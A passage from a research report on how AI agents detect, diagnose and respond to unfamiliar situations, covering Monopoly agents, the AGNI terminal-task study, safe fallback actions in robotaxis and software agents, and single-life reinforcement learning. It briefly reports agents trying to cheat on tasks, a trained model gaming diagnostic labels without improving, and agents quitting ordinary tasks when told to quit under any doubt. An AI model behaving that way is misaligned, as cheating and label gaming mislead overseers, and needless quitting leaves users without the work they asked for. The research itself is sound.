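An agent of this kind can then use the diagnosis to choose a correction. If a tank fills faster than predicted, the agent could correct the inflow rate and keep the rest of its knowledge. Mohan and colleagues want agents to retain their earlier knowledge and adapt orders of magnitude faster than full retraining would allow. This approach requires a model with some part that the agent can change to fit the facts.

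*A neurosymbolic cognitive architecture framework for handling novelties in open worlds* (Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider range of methods. *Industrial brain* (2025), which presents a related system for industry, lists them as symbolic planning, counterfactual reasoning, reinforcement learning and computer vision. Combining these methods gives the agent different ways to respond to a change. If a door now needs a key, and the agent already has the concepts of doors and keys, it can make a new plan. If it has no model of the action it needs, it can try to learn one through reinforcement learning, although R1 (survival) rules out trial and error in fail-hard environments.

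A diagnosis should also look for new opportunities. In *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021) consider changes that make a task impossible unless the agent uses the new element. An agent that treated every novelty as a threat could not finish such a task.

Thai and colleagues work through a complete repair in Monopoly. A player with 500 dollars pays the fine to leave jail. The agent's rules set the fine at 50, so it predicts a balance of 450, but it observes 477. It reruns the same rules with the fine left open, allowing any whole number from 1 to 500, and rejects every value that does not produce the observed balance:

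500 − fine = 477, so fine = 23.

The agent replaces 50 with 23 in its rules and plans its next moves accordingly.

This search can also find more than one explanation. A fine of 50 with a new rebate of 27 explains the balance equally well, and the agent would need another observation, such as the result of a different payment, to tell the two explanations apart. Thai and colleagues run several modules side by side, each looking for one type of change. Their planner also simulates only a few moves ahead with the revised rules, partly to limit the effect of a wrong diagnosis.

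### The Monopoly evaluation

The team that created the simulator evaluated this agent without knowing anything about its methods, and the agent's developers were told nothing about the novelties it would face. The team ran at least 600 tournaments of 100 games each, introducing one of more than 60 novelties at an unannounced point in each tournament.

They tested three types of novelty at three levels of difficulty. In eight of the nine combinations, the agent detected the change in every trial. In the ninth, hard relation novelties, it detected 80 per cent. It raised no false alarms. It missed some relation novelties because it never took the action that would have revealed them. For example, a player who never owns all the green properties won't discover a new rule about building on them.

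Thai and colleagues report wins relative to a baseline of 65 per cent. Converting their figures to ordinary win rates gives averages, over the nine combinations, of about 88.6 per cent before the changes and 88.2 per cent afterwards. After a change, the agent's win rate ranged from 73.6 per cent with hard interaction novelties to 98.7 per cent with easy action novelties.

The evaluators measured detection and wins, so these figures don't measure how often the agent's diagnosis was right. The logic program that worked out the jail fine could be too slow for a tournament, so the developers replaced it with Python code. Each tournament had only one novelty, so the agent never had to separate the effects of two changes.

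The developers ran the same planner with and without the novelty-handling component, which detects and diagnoses changes. The component raised the agent's win rate from 76.4 to 83.2 per cent in games with action novelties, from 72.5 to 89.6 per cent in those with interaction novelties, and from 68.5 to 81.9 per cent in those with relation novelties. The agent still won most of its games without the component, and some of the changes barely affected play.

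### Breaking one assumption at a time

Unlike a Monopoly agent, a language-model agent has no explicit list of rules to compare events with, and its assumptions show only in what it does. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore look for assumptions in successful runs by agents that type commands into a computer terminal. Their pipeline, AGNI, alters the computer so that one assumption behind a successful run no longer holds.

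OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 attempts a task eight times, and AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds. The same model, in other roles, then reads the attempts and lists assumptions the instructions don't guarantee, such as a folder being writable. The assumptions concern what the agent observes, how it can act, what it is permitted to do, or how the computer responds. AGNI then makes one assumption false, leaving the instructions and the test for success unchanged.

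AGNI accepts an altered task only if the original solution fails, a revised solution succeeds, and GPT-5.5 solves the task at least once in eight new attempts. It also checks that the successful attempts dealt with the change, and rejects the task if GPT-5.5 tried to cheat in any attempt.

Singh and colleagues built 140 pairs of original and altered tasks from the Endless Terminals collection, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Seven models attempted each task five times, with at most 32 turns per attempt. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on the original tasks and then on the altered ones.

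| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
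| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Some fall in success rates was inevitable, because AGNI keeps only changes that break a known solution. The figures measure how well agents recover from such a change, but not how often an ordinary software update would stop them. The changes in ranking are more informative. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 points on the original tasks but lost to it by 12 on the altered ones, so a developer who compared only success rates on the original tasks could easily choose the model that copes worse with change.

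AGNI's changes were relevant to other models even though it took its assumptions from GPT-5.5's runs. Every model used the altered part of the computer in more than 90 per cent of its attempts on each set of altered tasks.

### From evidence to diagnosis

To find out how much of the loss came from not knowing what had changed, Singh and colleagues added an exact description of the change to the instructions, with no advice on how to respond. They then calculated how much of the lost performance this restored:

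recovery = (success when told − success when not told) / (success on original task − success when not told)

On Endless Terminals, recovery averaged 71.7 per cent and ranged from 59.2 to 82.1 per cent across the models. At the average rate, a model that had fallen from 90 to 60 per cent would recover to about 81.5 per cent. These figures probably overstate the value of diagnosing a change during a task, because an agent that knows about the change from the start can plan for it and has nothing to undo. The remaining loss shows that some agents fail even when they know exactly what has changed.

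Agents that weren't told about the change had often seen evidence of it anyway. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label how far each attempt on the altered Endless Terminals tasks progressed. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was wrong at almost the same rate, in 80.6 and 80.0 per cent of attempts. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the change in 78.5 per cent of attempts and found a way past it in 77.5 per cent, while Grok-4.20 did so in 55.3 and 47.1 per cent. Grok-4.20 therefore failed to diagnose about three in ten of the problems it had recognised, compared with about one in forty for GPT-5.5.

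The labels may be biased because GPT-5.5 labelled its own attempts and had information about the change and the outcome in each case. A simpler measure supports the same conclusion, though it relies on the same labeller. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7 per cent of its attempts, compared with 9.8 per cent for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 also made such mistakes. In one task, the agent had to count the lines containing words such as "ERROR" in log files. AGNI had stored the files in a different text encoding, which put an extra zero byte after each letter, so an ordinary search found nothing. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 treated the zero counts as suspicious, repeated the search and reported that the words were absent. GPT-5.4-mini, a weaker model overall, inspected the bytes in one of its attempts, decoded the files and found 4, 3 and 8 matching lines.

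In another task, an agent found the cause of a problem but misjudged its consequence. The agent had to use Git, a program that records a project's history, to restore an updated biography that mentioned Stanford. AGNI had set Git to reuse an earlier decision in favour of the old text. In two attempts, Kimi-2.6 saw that Git had reused that decision and that the old biography was still there. In one, it checked the text against the request and retrieved the missing update. In the other, it accepted Git's report that the conflict was resolved and declared the job finished.

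More thinking between commands helped some models. When Singh and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its success on altered tasks rose from 41.5 to 61.9 per cent. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7 per cent, and fell to 70.8 per cent at high effort.

### Training on changed environments

Ordinary training doesn't close the gap. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on 8,000 unaltered terminal tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3 to 56.9 per cent on unaltered test tasks, but only from 7.1 to 11.1 per cent on altered ones.

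They then replaced half of the training tasks with altered tasks from AGNI. Success on altered test tasks reached 27.6 per cent, with almost no loss on the original tasks. It reached 29.5 per cent when the training set contained each task in both its original and altered forms. Including both forms may have helped the model learn when a change requires a different strategy.

The best results came from also requiring the model to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. A model trained this way succeeded on 37.9 per cent of altered tasks and 64.3 per cent of originals. Adding rewards for particular labels and patterns of commands helped little or did harm. One scheme rewarded the model for trying new fixes after it had labelled a command as diagnosing or revising. The model then used one of those labels soon after a failure 88.2 per cent of the time,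 up from 31.5, but it did not get better at diagnosis, and its success on altered tasks fell to 25.1 per cent.

AGNI produced the changes used in both training and testing, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the kind of change it makes. On altered TB-Lite tasks, which came from a different collection, success rose only from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent. Each task also contained a single change and ran in an isolated environment where, unlike in a fail-hard environment, a failed command did no lasting damage.

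### When one response fits every explanation

An agent may not need a full diagnosis if one response is safe whatever the cause turns out to be. Let E be the set of explanations that still fit the evidence, and h the highest acceptable risk. The agent can take action *a* without finding out more if

P(serious harm | *a*, e) ≤ h for every e in E.

Slowing to a crawl and stopping meets this condition for the sliding forklift, whether the cause is oil, worn brakes or a heavy load. People often act this way. Marron and colleagues show motorists in Japan in 2011 turning round and driving away from a tsunami. The motorists needed to know where the water was and which way it was moving, but not what had caused it. *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (2021) applies a similar idea to machines. One algorithm decides whether an emergency is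 imminent, and another replaces the policy's actions for the next few steps. The method has no separate stage for finding the cause.

For example, in one AGNI task, a script wouldn't start because its first line contained an invisible extra character. GPT-5.4-mini identified two possible causes, a wrong program path or Windows line endings, but never checked which was right. It started the script in a way that bypassed the first line, which works in both cases, and completed the task.

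Across all the attempts, however, diagnosis was associated with success. GPT-5.5 completed the task 96 per cent of the time when it got past an obstacle after diagnosing it, and 68 per cent when it got past without a diagnosis. For Grok-4.20 the figures were 64 and 20 per cent. Diagnosis may not have caused all of this difference, since simple changes are probably easier both to diagnose and to overcome.

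*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier Monopoly agent that reads many current values, such as rents, directly from the game and chooses each move by looking one step ahead. Independent evaluators found that it detected representation novelties in only 32 to 52 per cent of trials, yet it won 75 to 82 per cent of games after they appeared, about as many as before. An agent that keeps checking the current board can cope with a rearranged one without detecting the change. But with hard class novelties, its win rate fell from 76.5 to 28.9 per cent, little better than chance in a four-player game, while the best competing agent won 43.2 per cent.

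The condition can also fail if the list of explanations, E, leaves out the true one. If the forklift slid because the floor has started to give way, stopping with a heavy load could be the worst choice, and the agent would stop confidently because E did not include a collapsing floor. An agent should therefore keep checking whether its response has the expected effect, and add explanations to the list if it doesn't.

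A safe response can take too long. An underwater vehicle that meets an unfamiliar oil plume could surface and report it, but surfacing might take hours. If the vehicle can work out how the plume is spreading, it may be able to continue its mission. *Learning Unknown Event Models* (Molineaux and Aha, 2014) tests an agent that distinguishes between forms of surprise and builds models of the unknown events behind them. In simulations, its plans had significantly lower execution costs than those of an agent that did not learn such models.

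The forklift faces the same problem once it has stopped, because it can't deliver anything while standing still. It needs to learn enough about why it slid to choose between another route, a lower speed and a repair. It can start by braking gently on clean floor. If it stops normally, it can take another route without knowing what kind of oil was in the aisle. If it slides again, oil in the aisle is not the whole explanation. If it then puts down the load and still slides, the brakes are the likely cause.

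## Taking a safe default action

The sliding forklift could test its brakes because it had already stopped and nothing was about to hit it. Stopping was its default action. A default action can be a single movement, such as braking, or a procedure that takes hours, such as flying home. It should bring the agent to a state where it can wait for information, for help or for the danger to pass.

A default action is safe only if it meets four conditions. The agent must be able to reach the safe state from where it is now, and it must be able to get there with whatever still works. The state must stay safe for as long as the agent has to remain in it. The action must also not move the danger to someone else.

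Engineers have long built such actions into machines. Driving standards define one for cars, the minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue. A drone returns to base. A spacecraft in safe mode switches off what it doesn't need, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions. A software agent can stop and ask its user what to do. Each of these actions can fail any of the four conditions, as the table shows.

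| Default action | Out of reach | Something it needs has failed | Doesn't stay safe | Endangers others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stops | The tunnel has no hard shoulder | The car can't see what is beside it | Fast traffic comes round a bend | An ambulance is stuck behind it |
| Drone returns to base | The battery can't beat the headwind | The drone has lost its satellite signal | The landing pad is occupied and the battery is low | The route home crosses a crowd |
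| Spacecraft enters safe mode | It is tumbling too fast to steady itself | Its antenna points the wrong way | A battery overheats before anyone can help | It drifts towards another satellite |
| Software agent stops and asks | It has already sent the payment | The messaging service is down | A website stays offline until someone answers | Colleagues rely on half-updated records |

### Reaching a safe state and staying there

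A default action can become impossible before the agent needs it. Suppose a drone's default is to fly home. It flies at 15 metres per second in still air and has travelled 6 kilometres with a tailwind of 10 metres per second. The trip out took four minutes, but the return against the same wind would take 20. If the battery has 15 minutes left when something goes wrong, the drone will come down on the way home, perhaps onto a road. It passed its last safe turning point at 4.75 kilometres, while everything still seemed normal. An agent therefore has to keep checking that its default action is still possible. Moldovan and Abbeel's exploration method similarly limits the agent to places from which it can probably return.

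How long a state must stay safe depends on when help will come. Suppose a car stopped in a traffic lane has a 0.1 per cent chance per minute of being hit by another vehicle. Over five minutes the risk is about 0.5 per cent, but over two hours it is about 11 per cent. The same stop may be acceptable near a recovery crew but too dangerous on a remote road.

NASA lost the Mars Global Surveyor orbiter in November 2006 after a failure of this kind. According to the agency's preliminary findings, published in April 2007, the spacecraft had turned to an angle that exposed one of its batteries to direct sunlight. Its programmed safety response didn't check whether the battery would overheat at that angle. Both batteries ran down, and a wrongly pointed antenna kept the spacecraft from reporting its condition.

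### One car that moved and many that stopped

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told NHTSA in a recall report the following month that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and ordered the car to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

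Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, because other drivers may run into a stationary car. The Cruise car was able to drive to the kerb, but doing so endangered the woman beneath it. It had already stopped, and moved again because its software made a single mistake in classifying the collision. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision. A simpler rule would keep a car still after any impact until a person has looked underneath, however the software classifies the collision.

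Standing still can also do harm, as it did in San Francisco's blackout of December 2025, when Waymo's cars waited for remote staff to confirm that they could cross intersections where the traffic lights were out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. A city supervisor who co-led a hearing on the stalled cars described fire trucks and buses stuck behind them. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo told the state regulator that stalled vehicles had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

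Requests from a whole fleet can quickly overwhelm its operators. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour, and each answer takes half a minute. Ten operators can answer 1,200 questions an hour, so they keep up. Now suppose that in a blackout each car needs an answer after every six minutes of driving. The operators can still answer only 1,200 questions an hour, so each car gets an answer every 50 minutes on average and spends about 44 of those minutes stopped in the road.

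Asking also requires a working connection. The power failure knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A default action that relies on a phone network can therefore fail during the same event that makes it necessary.

Clearing the cars was also a problem. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have had to move certain cars first. That is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a hearing, reports that the surge of requests also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. City officials and Waymo agreed that companies relied too much on emergency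 crews to remove disabled vehicles.

Waymo's main technical fix was to give its cars information about regional outages so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. The cars use the default less often as a result, but it is no safer when they do. During the blackout, Waymo also used a default for the whole fleet, telling its cars to pull over and park, then bringing them back to depots in waves. Under AB 1777, a California law passed in 2024, emergency officials can order a fleet out of an area, and from July 2026 the company must, within two minutes, direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. But a car waiting for an answer in a blocked street may be unable to obey.

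Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis would respond properly to an earthquake. Such proof becomes more important as fleets spread. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission approved an updated passenger safety plan for Waymo's larger service area and new vehicle model (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). A convincing test would have every vehicle in the fleet take its default action at once, with the phone network down.

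### Agents that stop and ask

Unlike a vehicle, a software agent can stop without blocking a junction, but developers first have to get it to stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether a written instruction would make agents stop. They gave 12 language models 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The requests were harmless but left out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, and the agent may let in the wrong person if it doesn't ask which Alice Smith the user means.

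Each model attempted the tasks under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, and the second told the model it could quit at any time. The third said it must quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences, needed more information to act safely, or knew too little to judge what its actions might cause. Another language model then scored every run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

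On average, the third set raised safety by 0.40 points and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely mentioning the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 per cent of its tasks under the third set, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no change in helpfulness. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly.

The overall average understates how much helpfulness the models that quit most often lost. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 points in safety but lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, and GPT-4o alone lost 0.31. The open models' helpfulness rose by about 0.04, which offset much of that loss in the average, although five of those six quit fewer than 9 per cent of tasks. All models except GPT-5 also started below 1.2 out of 3 in helpfulness, so most had little to lose. GPT-5, which started at 1.96, is probably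 the most encouraging case. It quit only 12 per cent of tasks, gained 0.33 in safety and lost 0.06 in helpfulness.

All 144 tasks contained a risk, so the study doesn't show how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon ordinary work. Risky requests are rarer in practice, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the times an agent quits. An agent that took the first rule literally could hardly send any email, because almost any email might have some negative consequence.

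In the study, quitting ended the task immediately, which isn't always safe. Suppose an agent has taken an online shop offline to update its prices, then finds two conflicting price lists. If it quits then, the shop stays closed until someone notices. It should restore the old prices, reopen the shop and then ask which list is correct. It can only do this if it saved the old prices before it started, so agents need to prepare a safe default in advance.

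Agents also have options between finishing a task and quitting. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) includes 55 tasks that test whether an agent knows when to stop, narrow the scope of an action or ask. The tasks involve no attacker. The requests are benign but ambiguous, urgent or hard to undo, and the agent works with real tools in an isolated environment. A safe agent first inspects the environment without changing anything. For example, if a user asks it to clear out old customer records, it might list them, archive the obvious duplicates and ask about the rest.

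Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 12 models tested, but its runs still ended unsafely in 11 of the 55 tasks, or 20 per cent. The rate was 30.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 61.8 per cent for GLM-4.7-Flash, and it exceeded one third for nine of the models. Many agents can therefore do damage just because a request is incomplete, without an attacker or an unusual event.

Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the runs, which may have favoured it. The 55 tasks were scored only for safety, so an agent that refused every request would have got full marks. A developer can't tell from these results whether a model found a sensible smaller action or did nothing.

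### Safe in every world that remains possible

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes a precise rule for when an agent has enough evidence to act. The rule resembles the test for the forklift, which could act without a full diagnosis if one response was safe under every remaining explanation. *SafeCommit* applies that test to agents that rely on stored memories, which may be outdated, contradictory or planted by an attacker.

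Suppose an agent has to delete temporary files and email a colleague to say that it has finished. Its memory lists a folder to delete and an address to write to. In one possible world, both are correct. In another, the folder now holds shared results, so deleting it would be harmful. In a third, the address is wrong, so sending the email would be harmful. Neither action is safe in all three worlds, so the agent must not take either yet.

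When a possible problem keeps the agent from acting, it chooses an easy check that could rule that problem out. Looking up who owns a folder may settle whether to delete it, and checking a staff directory may settle which address is right. Asking the user "Are you sure?" may not answer either question. If no useful check remains, the agent postpones the action, refers it to a person or gives up.

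To decide which worlds remain possible, SafeCommit scores each one by how badly it fits the evidence and discards those above a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using past cases in which they know the truth, so that the true world survives with probability at least 1 − α. If the agent acts only when an action is safe in every surviving world, its chance of taking an unsafe action is at most α. The list of worlds may also omit the true one from the start. If β is the probability of that omission, the limit becomes

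P(unsafe action) ≤ β + (1 − β)α.

With α at 5 per cent and β at zero, the limit is 5 per cent. If the true world is missing from the list one time in five, the limit rises to 24 per cent.

In a simulation with α at 5 per cent, an agent that acted on the single most plausible world took an unsafe action in 41.2 per cent of cases. SafeCommit reduced this to 2.6 per cent and completed 97.4 per cent of tasks, using an average of 0.55 checks. Without any checks, SafeCommit was just as safe, but it fell back to the safe default in 52.8 per cent of cases and completed only 44.7 per cent of tasks. Much of the benefit came from making any check before acting, since an agent that made one random check and then acted on its best guess was unsafe in only 4.8 per cent of cases.

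Akewar and Ranjan present this as a proof of concept, and their main experiment always included the true world in the list. When an agent is outside its design scope, the true world may contain something nobody thought to represent, so β could be close to 1 and the limit would guarantee almost nothing.

SafeCommit also treats its fallbacks of postponing, referring and giving up as conservative without testing whether they are safe in every remaining world, as it does for other actions. But waiting could be fatal for the car on the railway crossing, and the closed shop loses sales every hour. An agent should test its default like any other action and, if nothing passes, choose the option with the least expected harm.

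### The objection to fixed fallbacks

Wray and colleagues argue that a fixed fallback can't solve the problem. Their example is a drone that returns to base whenever it meets a situation it wasn't designed for. It fails R7 (perseverance) because it abandons its mission, and R8 (efficient improvement) because it will do the same next time. Designers also decide in advance what triggers the fallback and what the drone does then, so its survival depends on their assumptions when some of those have already proved wrong.

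Two incidents in San Francisco support this last point. Cruise's choice between stopping and pulling over depended on its software recognising the type of collision, and Waymo's request for confirmation depended on staff being able to answer in time.

An engineer can argue that a simple default is much easier to verify than a policy. If an emergency braking rule uses only the car's speed, the distance to the nearest object ahead and the grip of the road, with 50 levels for each, a computer can check all 125,000 combinations, but it can't check every image a camera might produce. One assumption can also fail while others still hold. Snow can hide the lane markings without affecting a braking rule that never uses them, and engineers can allow for a slippery road by assuming poor grip.

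The more a default action shares with the policy it replaces, the more likely both are to fail in the same situation. Suppose each fails in one situation in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together in one situation in a million. If the default also fails in one in ten of the situations where the policy fails, both fail together in one situation in 10,000, a hundred times as often. A default should therefore use different sensors and software from the main policy where possible, and should work without a network.

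Verification can show that a car's brakes engage when the rule requires it, but not that braking is right in a situation nobody described. For example, a car correctly following a verified braking rule could stop on a railway crossing, where stopping is dangerous.

The complaints that a fallback abandons the mission and learns nothing are weaker reasons to reject it, because the requirements apply to the whole agent and no single part has to meet them all. A drone could land, work out what went wrong and take off again, while other software learns from the recording. R7 and R8 rule out only an agent that has nothing except its fallback.

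### Constructing a response during the emergency

An agent could also work out its response during the emergency. *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* tests this idea on a simulated car. A neural network learns to compress and reconstruct images of streets without obstacles, so it reconstructs unfamiliar objects badly. The error is the average squared difference between each pixel of the camera image, Iₖ, and its reconstruction, Ĩₖ:

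e = (1/P) Σₖ (Iₖ − Ĩₖ)²,

where P is the number of pixel values. The software projects recent errors a few steps ahead and takes control from the policy if they look likely to stay above a threshold.

For the next 30 steps, the agent searches for actions that make the scene more familiar. At each step it sets the throttle, brake and steering, observes how fast the error changes, and updates a statistical model of how its actions affect that rate. It tries varied actions at first, then concentrates on those that work best. It aims for the slowest rise in error rather than the lowest error, because the error may keep rising as a car brakes towards an obstacle, even when braking is the best response.

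The tests used nine scenes, each with a stationary obstacle that the network had not been trained on, such as a vending machine or a motorcycle. At 20 kilometres per hour, the car avoided a collision in 71 per cent of runs on average, compared with 24 per cent when it acted at random and none when it did nothing. At 30 kilometres per hour, with the response triggered by hand, the figures were 68.8 and 25 per cent.

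Random steering is a weak baseline, and the main results don't compare the method with simply braking. At 20 kilometres per hour, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is realistic on a dry road, stops in about 2.2 metres. The method detected obstacles about 8 metres away on average, so a fixed rule to brake hard would probably have prevented most of the collisions, including many that the search failed to avoid. This supports the engineer's argument, at least for stationary obstacles in town. The researchers say they aimed only to show that reducing unfamiliarity can guide an agent away from danger, not to build the best obstacle avoidance.

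The method also treats a familiar view as a safe one. The error dropped sharply when the car turned towards the next lane and the obstacle left the camera's view. In these tests the car had avoided the obstacle, but the error would also drop if a danger was still there but out of view. After the Cruise collision, for example, a forward camera might have shown an ordinary street while the woman lay under the car.

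Searching for a response makes more sense when designers can't provide a reliable default. The paper gives the example of an aircraft that becomes hard to control near the ground, where climbing would return it to conditions it can handle. A car could combine the two approaches by braking first and searching for another response only if braking won't be enough.

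## Continuing the task when goals conflict

Perseverance means continuing or returning to the assigned task after meeting an unfamiliar situation. For example, a car that has braked safely still has to deliver its passenger.

Suppose an underwater vehicle has a 10 per cent chance each day of meeting something outside its design scope, and abandons its survey whenever that happens. It will finish a one-day survey 90 per cent of the time but a 30-day survey only 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). False alarms would make it give up even more often. Giving up can also hurt the people who depend on the task, for example if a drone carrying blood to a patient turns back.

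R3 (many objectives) covers long missions as well as competing goals, and Wray and colleagues want an agent to persevere in all its tasks. A forklift that finds oil in one aisle can make its other deliveries first, but it has to keep track of the deliveries it postponed and detect when it can resume them.

R7 (perseverance with zero-shot adaptation) requires the agent to manage this on the first attempt. The agent may use everything it already knows and learn during the encounter, but it can't start again. This is possible only if its goal is separate from its usual method. A forklift told to take a pallet to the loading bay can look for another route when aisle 4 is closed, but one told only to drive down aisle 4 has no goal left to pursue.

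### One attempt in a changed environment

In *You Only Live Once*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) turn this demand into a learning problem called single-life reinforcement learning. An agent with experience from one environment must complete the same task in a changed one, in a single long attempt with no human help and no resets. Their example is a robot that must fetch an object from a collapsed building it knew before the disaster.

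The usual method, fine-tuning, continues to train the agent's existing policy on the rewards it receives in the new environment. These may be rare. In the collapsed building, for example, the robot might receive a reward only when it finds the object. Until then it relies on its old estimates of how promising each state is, which are unreliable for states it has never visited. If it overestimates an unfamiliar state, it may wander there indefinitely.

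Chen and colleagues propose a method called QWALE, which rewards the agent for returning to familiar states. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability q(s) that state s comes from the agent's earlier experience. The agent then learns from an adjusted reward:

r′(s) = r(s) − log(1 − q(s)).

A state with q = 0.9 earns a bonus of about 2.3, and one with q = 0.1 earns about 0.1. Rewarding familiarity alone could lead the agent back to where it started, so the discriminator is trained with more weight on earlier states from which the agent expected to succeed. On a scale from 0 to 1, a state valued at 0.8 counts about 1.8 times as much as one valued at 0.2. The bonus therefore tends to pull the agent towards familiar states near the goal.

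The tests of QWALE used four simulated tasks, with ten runs each and a limit of 200,000 steps per run. Runs that didn't finish count as 200,000 steps in the averages.

| Task | What changed | Successes in 10 runs, fine-tuning → QWALE | Average steps, fine-tuning → QWALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a mug to a coaster | The mug starts in a new place | 7 → 9 | 123,700 → 44,400 |
| Move a point to a target | A strong wind blows it sideways | 1 → 8 | 198,100 → 61,000 |
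| Run as a simulated cheetah | Hurdles block the way | 5 → 10 | 128,900 → 74,300 |
| Close a microwave and a cabinet | Both start open, and earlier data showed only one open at a time | 6 → 8 | 112,500 → 79,900 |

QWALE succeeded in 35 of the 40 runs and fine-tuning in 19. Fine-tuning with a bonus for exploring new states succeeded in 15, so exploring more was not enough. Each task had only ten runs, and the difference in the kitchen task could easily be due to chance.

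These results depend on Chen and colleagues' assumption that the agent can recover from any mistake. They modified the cheetah's environment so that the cheetah could, with difficulty, get up after flipping over. A real robot that breaks a leg at the first hurdle can't go on to learn from later ones. The agent must also be able to reach the familiar states. If the stairs in the collapsed building are gone, the bonus may keep drawing the robot towards rooms on the far side of the gap, and possibly into the gap itself. Under R2 (irreversibility), an agent can't assume that either condition holds.

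Wray and colleagues also object that seeking familiar states can conflict with pursuing the mission directly. This is a serious problem for a robot exploring a cave, where everything ahead is unfamiliar. It matters less for QWALE in these tests because the changed environments still contained many states from the original one. QWALE is also slow. It needed an average of 44,400 steps to move a mug, which would take 74 minutes at ten actions a second.

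An agent may adapt faster if it already has several ways of acting. In *Adapt On-the-Go*, Chen, Chada and colleagues (2023) present a method that lets a robot choose among behaviours it has already learned, based on how valuable each seems in the current situation, and adapt them during a single attempt. They report that the method adapts more than twice as efficiently as existing methods. A real four-legged robot used it to move forward with roller skates on its feet.

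### Kinds of conflict

The agents in these experiments each had one task and no rules to obey. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2025) considers agents that can't satisfy all of their goals, orders, laws and social norms. The paper uses the word "constraints" for all four, and sorts the conflicts between them by cause. The forklift examples in the table were added for this report.

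| Type of conflict | Cause | Example for a forklift |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory constraints: infeasibility | Two constraints demand opposite things | One rule says to keep the loading door shut, another to keep it open |
| Contradictory constraints: incommensurability | The constraints appeal to values with no common unit | Filming the staff room would make deliveries faster but invade workers' privacy |
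| Mutually exclusive actions: resource contention | There isn't enough time, space or another resource for every required action | Two urgent deliveries are due at once |
| Mutually exclusive actions: causal preclusion | Satisfying one constraint makes another impossible | Clearing a fire exit means blocking the first-aid room |
| Uncertainty: epistemic | The agent lacks knowledge about the world | Someone may be standing behind the pallets |
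| Uncertainty: probabilistic | The outcome depends on chance | The stack falls one time in 50 when moved |

Developers can often find contradictory constraints before deployment by checking the rules against each other. Jones and colleagues therefore focus on mutually exclusive actions and uncertainty, which arise when an agent applies sensible rules to a particular situation.

They outline a five-step process for such conflicts:

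1. Recognise that the conflict is new, before acting on the existing policy.
2. Assess its type and structure.
3. Work out what other information about the situation might be relevant.
4. Propose courses of action, evaluate them and select one.
5. Carry it out while checking that it resolves the conflict.

If none of the candidates in step 4 is good enough, the agent can return to step 3 and look for more information. To find out what knowledge these steps require, Jones and colleagues worked through scenarios in which an agent commands a naval ship.

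### A sailor overboard

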